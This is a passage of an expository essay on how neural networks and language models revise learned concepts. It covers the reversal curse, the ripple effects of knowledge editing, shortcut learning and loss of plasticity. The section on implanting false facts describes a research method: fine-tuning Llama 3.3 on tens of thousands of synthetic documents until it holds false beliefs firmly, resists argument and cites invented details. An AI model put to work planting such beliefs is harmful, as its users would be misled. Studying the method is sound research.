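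Rogers and McClelland answered with a simulation in which the data stayed the same. They trained the Rumelhart network to give an item's appearance, such as its colour, in response to every question, and its other properties only when the question called for them. After 500 passes the network grouped the items largely by colour, so red plants and red animals tended to fall together. After 2,500 passes it grouped them into trees, flowers, birds and fish. These new groups cut across the old ones, so splitting the colour groups more finely could not have produced them. Rogers and McClelland suggest that one might even call the later system incommensurate with the earlier one, a term from the debate about scientific revolutions.

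The regrouping happened because the network learned the ever-present colours first. The remaining error came from the other properties, which pointed consistently to the same groups whichever question the network was answering. Small weight changes also produced a reorganisation in grokking, where they replaced a table of answers with a procedure based on rotation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. People's sudden insights may likewise follow unseen progress.

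These simulations disprove the claim that gradual learning can only refine existing groups. But a theory also explains why things belong together, and Rogers and McClelland concede that the simulations leave out causal knowledge and the ability to give explanations. They conjecture that this is because the content of the training data is too limited, not because of how the network learns, but they offer no simulation to test this.

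The researchers also supplied the properties that made the better grouping possible, whereas scientists often have to discover them. Gureckis's *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition* addresses part of this problem by using a network that works from raw image pixels instead of hand-coded features. Even so, a network can regroup on its own only if its data contain evidence for the better grouping and it trains long enough to use that evidence. If training stops while the incorrect output "pine has leaves" is still near its peak, the error stays in the weights until someone corrects it.

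## Does a correction reach everything it should, and nothing else?

Correcting one answer can spoil others that were right, as when correcting the penguin's score lowered the robin's. It can also leave related answers wrong. For example, a model may answer that penguins don't fly but still recommend a net over their pool to stop them from flying away. Both problems occur in language models, sometimes after the same correction.

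### An exception among even numbers

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, tested how far an exception spreads, using whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Models learned to label numbers "positive" or "negative" according to their divisors. (The prompts explained that the labels had nothing to do with a number's sign.) The examples in the first stage fitted the rule that multiples of 2 are positive, but they included no multiples of 4. The second stage introduced multiples of 4 as negative and replayed examples from the other groups. Park and Choi left out numbers such as 10 and 15 so that the groups would not overlap:

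| Group | Members | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twos | Even, but not multiples of 3, 4 or 5 (2, 14, 22) | 8 positive | 8 positive |
| Threes | Odd multiples of 3, but not of 5 (3, 9, 21) | 16 negative | 8 negative |
| Fours | Multiples of 4, but not of 5 (4, 12, 16) | None | 8 negative |
| Fives | Odd multiples of 5, but not of 3 (5, 25, 35) | 8 positive | 8 positive |

Each stage had 32 examples, half of them positive. An ideal revision would change the label of the fours and leave the other groups alone.

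The seven models had between 4 and 32 billion weights. Three came from Google's Gemma 3 family, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1. Park and Choi trained each model in two ways: full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and LoRA, which freezes them and trains small matrices added alongside them.

After the first stage, the models generally labelled the fours positive, which was a reasonable guess from the examples, although they had never seen a labelled four. In the second stage, accuracy on the fours rose sharply in most models, but accuracy on the twos fell and only partly recovered, even though the training included as many twos as fours. The threes mostly kept their label.

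Final accuracy, averaged over the four groups, was between 76 and 84 percent with full fine-tuning and between 65 and 90 percent with LoRA. A model that learned the first stage perfectly and ignored the second would score 75 percent, because it would be right about three of the four groups. With LoRA, five of the seven models ended below that.

The fives serve as a control because they share the label "positive" with the twos but are odd. If the second stage had only made the models answer "negative" more often, accuracy should have fallen as much on the fives as on the twos. It generally fell less on the fives, and in one case, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and full fine-tuning, it rose. So the drop in accuracy depended on what the numbers had in common with the fours, and not only on their label.

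However, the fives are also much easier to tell apart from the fours, because they all end in 5. Twos and fours end in the same digits, and separating 14 from 16 requires the tens digit as well. This alone may explain why accuracy fell more on the twos. When Park and Choi let the fives include even numbers such as 10, accuracy on that group usually fell further.

The same pattern appeared without any training. Park and Choi put eight first-stage examples into the context, added up to eight fours labelled negative, and asked about new numbers. As the number of fours grew, the models did better on other fours and worse on the twos, with a smaller loss on the fives. Here the labels were no longer balanced, because with all eight fours added, the context had twelve negative examples and four positive ones. This imbalance could push any answer towards "negative", but the smaller loss on the fives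 suggests that it was only part of the cause. The models did better overall when the examples came in the order of the two stages than in shuffled order.

Learning the broad rule first did not necessarily reduce accuracy. Park and Choi compared the two-stage training with training on the second stage's examples from the start. The two-stage version had higher average final accuracy in all seven models with full fine-tuning and in six of seven with LoRA. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from the order, because the paper gives two incompatible accounts of how much training each version received. With LoRA, checkpoints of another model family, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, did better when they learned everything together.

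### Shared internal states

Park and Choi explain the spread by a "lifted state", a component inside the model that many cases reuse. The component has a filter, which determines how strongly each case activates it, and a value, φ. A case with activation a receives a × φ as the component's contribution to the answer. The name comes from lifted inference, a technique in probabilistic reasoning that does one calculation for a group of interchangeable individuals and splits the group when new evidence sets some of them apart.

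Suppose that 14 activates an "even number" state at 0.9 and 16 activates it at 0.8, and that a value of 1 pushes the answer towards "positive". Changing the value to −1 corrects 16, whose contribution goes from 0.8 to −0.8. But the contribution for 14 goes from 0.9 to −0.9. The two changes, −1.6 and −1.8, differ by only 0.2. Park and Choi prove the general limit. If the activations of two cases differ by at most ε₁ before the revision and ε₂ after it, then the changes they receive through the state differ by at most

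ε₁|φ₁| + ε₂|φ₂|

which here is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. To correct 16 alone, the model has to represent it differently, adjust the filter so that 16 no longer activates the state, or outweigh the state's contribution from somewhere else.

The argument resembles the first-order rule for gradient descent, in which a correction spreads to cases that depend on the same weights. But the limit concerns activations, so it could also apply to a correction given in the context, which doesn't change the weights.

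The evidence for such states is mainly behavioural. In five models, Park and Choi also compared the groups' activations in the feed-forward layers during full fine-tuning. The twos and fours moved apart during the first stage, but relative to their distances from the threes and fives, they became closer or stayed close. This relative closeness declined when the second stage began. That fits the account, but Park and Choi leave to future work the causal test of altering the activations to see whether the answers change. Several groupings could also produce the same errors, including parity, since the twos and fours are even and the other two groups are odd.

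### The reversal curse

Twos and fours changed together because the model represented them similarly. A model can also represent two logically equivalent statements so differently that training on one doesn't affect the other.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used invented celebrities to show that a model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model with 175 billion weights, on statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings. The model then produced the right name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When training put the names first, the model was right 50 percent of the time in the trained direction and never in the reverse direction, where it gave the correct name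 no higher probability than a random name from the same data. Training on paraphrases, changing the model's size and adding other facts in both orders did not help.

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It could name a parent of a famous person 79 percent of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data and because its developer may have trained it not to reveal personal information. GPT-4 could easily reverse the original statement when it was in its context, so the failure was not one of logic.

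Berglund and colleagues could not find a remedy, but others since have. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added seemingly uninformative sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and no reversed facts. A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50 percent of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

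A table for one married couple gives an idea of why this works. Each entry is the strength with which the person in the question brings up the person in the answer:

| Question about | Answer "Alice" | Answer "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 (from "Alice is Alice") | 1 (from "Alice's husband is Bob") |
| Bob | x (never trained) | 1 (from "Bob is Bob") |

In the simplified transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse, gradient descent favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows follow a common pattern. The square of this table's norm is x² + 3 + 2|1 − x|, so the norm falls from √5 (about 2.24) at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The added sentences therefore make the reverse link part of the simplest solution. Without them, the only trained entry is the 1 for "Alice's husband is Bob", and the simplest solution leaves x at zero. The full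 proof covers many couples but only one layer, and it assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

A model that answers in both directions may still store the fact twice, once for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide part of a sentence and have the model fill it in. With these methods, one model correctly answered 86.4 percent of reversed questions about fictional celebrities and another answered 45 percent, while ordinary training yields almost no correct answers. But accuracy was zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, so in effect the models had to practise the reverse direction.

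Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for 20 facts with those for their reversals, and found them far apart. A linear classifier also couldn't separate fact–reversal pairs from some kinds of unrelated or loosely related pairs. They conclude that the models probably keep two entries for each fact, though a more complicated link between them remains possible. If they are right, correcting one entry could leave the other unchanged.

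The gap is much smaller in larger recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original passage. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. Letting the model reason before it answered cut the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse when the order was reversed.

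Calderon and colleagues infer that models do link the two parts of a fact in both directions, and that the difficulty is in recall. The multiple-choice result is weaker support for this than it seems, because the options give the model a place to start. If a question asks which band played its first gig at a certain club and lists Oasis as an option, the model can go from each band to its first gig, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning at length may help in the same way, by producing candidates to check. Wikipedia facts may also appear in both orders elsewhere in the training text, so these results don't show that learning a fact in one order now teaches a model the other.

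A model that reversed every statement would also make mistakes, such as inferring from "all penguins are birds" that all birds are penguins. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states that swapping the two parts of a statement is valid only when the relation between them has a proper inverse, and that other swaps test for "over-reversal".

### Ripple effects

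Reversing a fact is only one of the inferences that should follow from a correction. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test with thousands of edits and checked what happened to facts within two steps of each one. For instance, an edit might give the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Six kinds of question follow:

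- Logical consequences: is Prince now Nicholas's sibling?
- Facts about the new answer: what are the professions of Prince's siblings?
- Facts that lead to the subject: who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which Prince founded?
- Other names: who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson?
- Other correct answers: is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sister?
- Unrelated properties: is Prince's mother still the same?

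Cohen and colleagues applied three editing methods, including ROME, to models with up to 20 billion weights. Average accuracy was 38 to 66 percent, even though they counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Accuracy was at least 86.8 percent when questions used another name for the subject. But with ROME on GPT-2, it was 26.5 percent on logical consequences and about 38 percent on each type of two-step question. It was also 37.6 percent on properties that should have stayed the same, so the edits failed to change some facts that depended on the correction and altered others that didn't.

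Well-known subjects were particularly difficult. After ROME was used to edit facts in a model called GPT-J, the model's accuracy on the logical consequences of those edits was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because more of what the model stores about a popular subject has to change.

Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They left the weights alone and put the new fact into the context, introduced by the words "Imagine that". On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. They also examined 200 failures for each combination of method and model. The model still gave the old answer in only 20 to 27 percent of ROME's failures. In the rest, the edit had changed the answer, either to a new wrong one or to a statement that the answer was unknown.

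Later studies also find that the consequences of an edit are difficult for models, but they differ on which kind is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on two-step questions and that accuracy falls further as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging category. In Cohen and colleagues' results for GPT-2, the hardest kind depended on the editing method. ROME did worst on logical consequences, while MEND, which trains a second network to shape each edit, scored 39.1 percent on those and 17.0 and 13.6 percent on the two sets of two-step questions.

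*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that an edit is more likely to carry over to a related fact when the two have similar gradients, as the first-order rule would predict. But facts can have similar gradients without being logically connected. The facts about Prince's mother and Prince's siblings may share many weights because both are about Prince, even though adding a sibling shouldn't change who his mother is.

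### What rational revision requires

So far the right answers have been easy to specify, but many corrections have only probable consequences. Philosophers have developed standards for these cases. In the AGM theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, a person either holds a belief or doesn't. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the person should restore consistency by giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. Someone who learns that penguins can't fly should give up "all birds fly" before "penguins are birds", because the second belief also explains why penguins have feathers and lay eggs. Bayesian theories use degrees of belief and revise each one in proportion to the evidence.

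*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) takes the Bayesian theory as its standard but lists twelve reasons why that standard is hard to apply to language models. One is that the right conclusion depends on background beliefs. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "nothing that isn't black is a raven", so seeing a green apple supports it. The apple would prove the claim if it were the last unseen object and every raven so far had been black, but it is almost no evidence if billions of objects remain unseen. A tester would therefore need to know a model's background beliefs to judge whether it has drawn the right conclusion.

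Some corrections also leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. A typical edit supplies only a statement such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or evidence to help interpret it.

Hase and colleagues also question whether ordinary training can teach a model to revise its beliefs at all. Predicting text from a fixed collection doesn't require a model to adjust its other beliefs when the world changes, and editing the model with a few more steps of the same training may not teach it to do so. As counterevidence, they cite a finding that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable.

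To avoid some of these problems, Hase and colleagues invented a small world in which they could calculate the ideal answer. They generated sentences about people and places from Wikidata, a public database, with known dependencies between facts. A person's education, for example, made certain occupations more likely. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text until it had memorised more than 90 percent of the 100,000 facts. Their ideal reasoner counts how often each statement occurs, adds 1 to every count, and turns the results into probabilities. It then works out a person's likely occupation by averaging over the places where the person may have studied:

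P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose there are two schools, one for architecture and one for music, and the text states eight times that Arthur Green went to the architecture school. The probability that he went there is 9/10, and the probability that he went to the music school is 1/10. If 80 percent of the architecture students and 5 percent of the music students become architects, the probability that Green is an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. An edit then adds the claim that Green studied music, with the weight of 1,000 observations. The probability for the music school rises to 1,001/1,010, and the probability that Green is an architect should fall to about 0.06.

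Hase and colleagues made such edits with a minimal form of LoRA. By the usual measures, the edits would count as successful, because the model gave the new answer to the edited question in every case and its answers about other people hardly changed. But where the edit should have changed another answer about the same person, the model's answer matched the ideal reasoner's only 1 percent of the time. In one example, it learned that Grace Stone Coates had studied at a university in San Salvador but not that she was now more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer. It also failed to raise its probability for the same statement followed by "is true".

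The 1 percent comes from a strict test of a weak model. The ideal reasoner infers a person's job from their education alone, which is correct in the invented world. Outside it, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she had attended a different university. The model was also tiny and, even before the edit, had not learned what words such as "not" and "or" meant. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Still, their result shows that an edit can look perfect on the question it targets and on unrelated questions, yet leave nearly everything that should follow from it uncorrected.

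### Implanting false facts in a large model

Editing a single sentence may simply give a model too little to work with. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared it with richer methods in Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion weights. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, from four groups of decreasing plausibility:

| Type of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
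| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event within the period of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with background and supporting reasons. They tried three ways of getting the fact into the model. For the first, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the one that worked best. For the second, they split the description into single statements and applied AlphaEdit, a newer editing method in the same family as ROME. For the third, they had a model write 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted,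 such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and fine-tuned Llama on them with LoRA. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because otherwise the model tended to bring up the fact when answering unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts: how widely the model applies the fact (generality), how well the fact withstands challenge (robustness), and how closely the model's internal representation of the fact resembles that of true statements. A second model judged most of the answers, and ambiguous ones did not count.

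One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked for things like code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, without mentioning the false fact. Models that had the prompt or had trained on documents generally applied the false facts, except for egregiously false ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit often picked up one aspect of a false fact but did not apply it consistently.

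Models held on to a false fact much more firmly when they learned it from training documents than when they were given it in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often returned to the true answer, while the models trained on documents mostly kept the false one and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented background.

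Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues used documents to implant six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and encouraged it in four ways to reason for longer and look for contradictions. None of these consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one case the model's reasoning described 350°F as common advice, but the model still chose 450°F. Once it adopted an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely switched to another.

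To examine the internal representations, they trained linear probes on true and false statements about other subjects. For both prompts and documents, the probes usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false, again except for the egregious ones. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and searched for any direction in the activations that would separate false from true on subjects the probe had not seen. With documents, however, this probe detected all but the most plausible false facts. Of those, it missed all the ones about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

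Such a difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact. The documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe was partly detecting this. They also implanted true facts in the same way, which controls for some effects of the method but not necessarily this one.

### Why documents worked, and where they failed

Besides their number, the documents had the advantage of being diverse. Slocum and colleagues identify this diversity as a main reason the fact generalised better from the documents than from paraphrases of the description. A textbook chapter, a recipe and a news report each connect the baking temperature with different things, so many kinds of question can later bring it up, whereas an AlphaEdit edit ties one subject to one new answer.

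The descriptions on which the documents were based already included possible consequences of the false fact, so the model may have read about some consequences that an edited model would have had to infer. The tests of generality still required more than repetition, because writing code for an oven is very different from continuing an article. But they don't show that the model worked out all the consequences by itself.

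Egregious falsehoods stayed brittle because they contradict so much else in the model. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a planet's year would grow with the square of its distance from the Sun, instead of with the power of 1.5. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 27 Earth years (5.2²) instead of about 12 (5.2^1.5). A model trained on 40,000 documents about inverse-cube gravity has still read many texts that give Jupiter's year as 12 Earth years, along with similar figures for other planets and moons. The model trained on this falsehood used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. Far less of the original training data conflicts with a fact such as Dustin Johnson's decision.

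All these experiments implant a falsehood rather than correct one. Hase and colleagues point out that nearly all tests of editing do this, and that earlier work found it easier to insert false answers than to fix real mistakes. A true correction usually fits the rest of what the model has learned, which should help it last. But a mistake that remains after training on an enormous amount of text may have a lot of support in that text, like the law of gravity in these experiments, which could make it harder to remove. Hase and colleagues suggest testing models on events that took place after their training, though these may not resemble old misunderstandings. Another option is to induce errors and then correct them, but the results could depend on how the errors were induced.

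## Why do some flawed concepts survive correction?

Some flawed concepts survive because much of the training text supports them, just as conflicting text kept the implausible implanted facts brittle. But flawed concepts also survive in networks whose training data contain the evidence needed to correct them. Three other causes can explain this, and each has its own test:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
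|---|---|---|
| The error signal has faded | Train on cases that the flawed concept gets wrong | The network soon learns the right answer |
| The network has become less able to change | Teach it something unrelated, and teach a fresh network the same thing | The fresh network learns it better |
| New training has covered the old knowledge without erasing it | Retrain on the old material and on comparable new material | The old material comes back faster |

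More than one of these causes can affect the same network.

### How a shortcut weakens the error signal

Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss, which gives the same kind of error signal as in a language model. The signal is p − y, where p is the probability the network gives a category and y is 1 if the category is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a photograph of a husky, the size of this signal is 0.5 while the network is guessing and gives "husky" a probability of 50 percent, but only 0.01 once that probability reaches 99 percent. It is just as small if the network reached 99 percent by relying on the snow in the background. A shortcut that works on the training data therefore removes most of the error the network could have used to learn a better feature.

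A classifier with two features shows how lopsided the result can be. Let its score for "husky" be

score = w₁ × snow + w₂ × shape

The snow feature is 3 if the photograph contains snow and −3 if it doesn't. The shape feature is 1 for a husky and −1 for any other dog. Snow gets the larger numbers because it fills most of the picture. In the training data, every husky stands on snow and no other dog does.

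Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the signal times the feature, so if both weights start at zero, the snow weight w₁ grows three times as fast as the shape weight w₂. When the probability of "husky" reaches 99 percent, the score is 4.6, with 4.14 from snow and 0.46 from shape. A husky on a beach then scores −4.14 + 0.46 = −3.68, a probability of 2.5 percent. If the photographs had plain backgrounds (snow = 0), the whole 4.6 would have had to come from shape.

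This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends it to features of different strengths. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples.

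Shortcuts don't have to be perfect to get ahead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simplified network. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share α of the training examples, and βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the shortcut and of the correct feature, the network learns the shortcut faster at first when

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

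With strengths of 3 and 1, snow gets ahead as long as it matches the label in more than two thirds of the photographs.

Preventing a network from becoming too confident can keep its error signal from fading. *Gradient Starvation* tests a method called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty for large output scores to the loss. In the experiment, networks had to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80 to 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a network that classified every digit correctly by shape could reach only 75 percent accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7 percent on the test images, and the penalty raised this to 68.4 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a network trained on greyscale images.

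The penalised network had still learned the shortcut. When the digits were blank and only the colour remained, both networks were right 9.4 percent of the time, so both were following the colour. But the penalised network was less confident in the colour, so the shape could outweigh it when both were present. The experiment is weakened by tuning every method's settings on the test data, which is impossible when nobody knows in advance how the shortcut will fail.

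The penalty would not help in the husky example, because the two features always agree there and their weights would still grow in the ratio of three to one. The data contain no evidence that snow is the wrong feature. A photograph of a husky on a beach would supply that evidence, and its signal of 0.975 would be almost a hundred times as strong as that of an ordinary training photograph. Such counterexamples are rare in most datasets, and a large network may simply memorise a few of them, as the networks in the grokking experiments first memorised their sums.

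### Features that the network has but hardly uses

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the correct feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the usual measure is its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classifies least accurately.

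| How often the background matched the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy with land and water backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy with a plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95 percent of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always | 38.4% | 94.0% |

On a grey background, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well, even the one that had never seen a bird in the wrong place. They had the features they needed, but two of them gave too much weight to the background.

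Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced only the last layer, which turns the features into a score, and trained the new one on a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common. In the husky example, such a set has as many huskies off the snow as on it, so the pushes on w₁ cancel out and only w₂ grows. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent because the background no longer helped with typical cases.

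They also revisited earlier experiments on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on a simple feature and ignore an equally predictive complex one. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network misclassified every image in at least one group whose halves disagreed. Yet a new last layer could still predict the harder feature from the network's activations with high accuracy. It failed only when the two halves always agreed in training and the bottom half was much harder to classify than the top, as with photographs of cars and trucks.

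Later tests have narrowed this claim. The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, so some of their bird features probably came from there. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) used a smaller network without this pretraining. A new last layer raised its accuracy on birds with the wrong background only from 67.4 to 73.3 percent.

The correct feature and the shortcut may also be mixed together before they reach the last layer. Many image classifiers produce a map for each feature, with one activation per region of the image, and then average the map into a single number. Suppose that a map has the value 1 where there is a husky (−1 for another dog) and 3 where there is snow (−3 for grass). With one region of each kind, the averages are:

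- husky on snow: 2
- husky on grass: −1
- another dog on snow: 1
- another dog on grass: −2

A husky on grass now has a lower value than another dog on snow, and no weight on this average can put them in the right order. A new last layer can correct this only by combining many features that mix breed and background in different proportions.

Chew and Wang measured the mixing with images that had a digit in one half and an object in the other. They swapped one half at a time and calculated how much of the resulting change in the output came from the object, which the network was supposed to classify. The object's share was 69.9 percent after ordinary training and 81.6 percent with a new last layer. When they replaced the averaging with a trained component that weights each region, the share rose to 95.2 percent, about the same as in a network trained without a shortcut. The component helps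 only if the two features are in different places. It brought no advantage for coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels.

Correcting a classifier's errors on one group of images can also make it less accurate on another. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrained the last layer of a skin cancer classifier. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in its training images had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, while none of the cancerous ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on cancerous lesions without a patch from 64 to 86 percent, but lowered accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 94 to 78 percent. Some of the units that the new layer still relied on responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. This last finding comes from activation maps,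 which Le and colleagues caution may be inaccurate.

Retraining the last layer repairs a flawed concept because of the counterexamples in the new data. Some studies had reported gains even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old, which suggested that the procedure itself might remove shortcuts. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the groups in both stages of training and found large gains only when the second set was better balanced than the first. When the two sets were equally balanced, retraining the last layer did about as well as ordinary training or slightly worse.

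Somebody usually has to know which cases those are. One method tries to avoid this by using the network's own errors. It weights each example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer and γ is a number the engineer chooses. With γ = 4, the husky on the beach would count about 47 times as much as a husky on snow. Hill and colleagues point out that this is another way of balancing the groups. The method still needs some photographs of huskies off the snow, and it would give the same extra weight to a photograph with a wrong label.

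### When a network becomes less able to change

Counterexamples help only if the network can still learn from them. In biology, a critical period is a time early in life when a temporary sensory deficit can do permanent damage. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (Achille et al., 2017) reports a similar effect in artificial networks. A deficit in the early training data, such as blurred images, can leave a network permanently worse even if all its later data are good.

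*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that the effect appears even in the deep linear networks that Saxe and colleagues used to explain stages of learning, so it doesn't depend on anything biological. It depends mainly on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

A small calculation suggests why the number of layers matters. Suppose that a network can learn a distinction from either of two cameras, and that the right one is out of focus at first. Let a₁ and a₂ be how much the network has learned from the left and right cameras, and let the error be zero when they add up to 1. By the time someone fixes the right camera, a₁ has reached 0.1 and a₂ is still 0.001. With two layers, each one grows in proportion to its own size:

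da₁/dt = 2a₁(1 − a₁ − a₂)/τ
da₂/dt = 2a₂(1 − a₁ − a₂)/τ

The ratio therefore stays at 100 to 1, and training ends with 0.99 for the left camera and 0.01 for the right. With a single layer, both would grow by equal amounts and end at 0.55 and 0.45. In the deeper network, a brief early deficit is enough to leave one camera with almost no influence on the output.

In this example, the damage lasts because the error disappears, as it does with a shortcut, and learning stops. Images from the right camera alone would produce a large error and restart learning. A flawed concept from early training may therefore be less permanent than the word "critical" suggests, if later data include cases where it fails.

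It is also hard to determine when a critical period occurs. According to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), Achille and colleagues found that it comes early in training but did not identify the exact pass through the data, and later work offered no systematic way to find it. The paper proposes a method for finding it, mainly to save computation, since some computation-heavy training techniques only help during that period.

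Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Researchers measure it by giving a network a series of new tasks and recording how well it learns each one, regardless of what it remembers of the earlier ones. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) used thousands of tasks based on ImageNet and found that the loss can be severe. Dohare and colleagues documented it again in 2024. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found it in DQN and Rainbow, two standard methods for training networks by trial and error. Ren and colleagues saw something similar in a language model they trained at length on biomedical text.

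One possible cause is dormant units. Most units output zero when their sum is negative, so a unit whose sum is negative for every input always outputs zero. A small change to its incoming weights doesn't affect the network's answer, so backpropagation gives those weights a slope of zero, and they don't change however large the error is. As more units become dormant, fewer remain to learn the next task.

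*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* reduced the problem with a modified unit called a CReLU, which has one output for positive sums and another for negative sums, so that one of them can always respond. This did not stop the networks from forgetting earlier tasks, so a network can regain its ability to learn and still suffer from interference.

*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives evidence that deep linear networks, which don't turn negative sums into zero, keep their plasticity. Critical periods occur in these networks, so they probably have a different cause from loss of plasticity. The paper's remedy for that loss is to give units a function based on sine and cosine waves, which keeps some advantages of a linear network while letting the network learn complicated features.

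*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites several explanations for loss of plasticity besides dormant units, including work from 2025 that attributes it to the curvature of the training error around the current weights. The experiments involve long series of tasks, so loss of plasticity is unlikely to explain why a single correction fails in a recently trained network. It more plausibly explains failures in a model that has gone through many rounds of further training.

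### Relearning as a test of what remains

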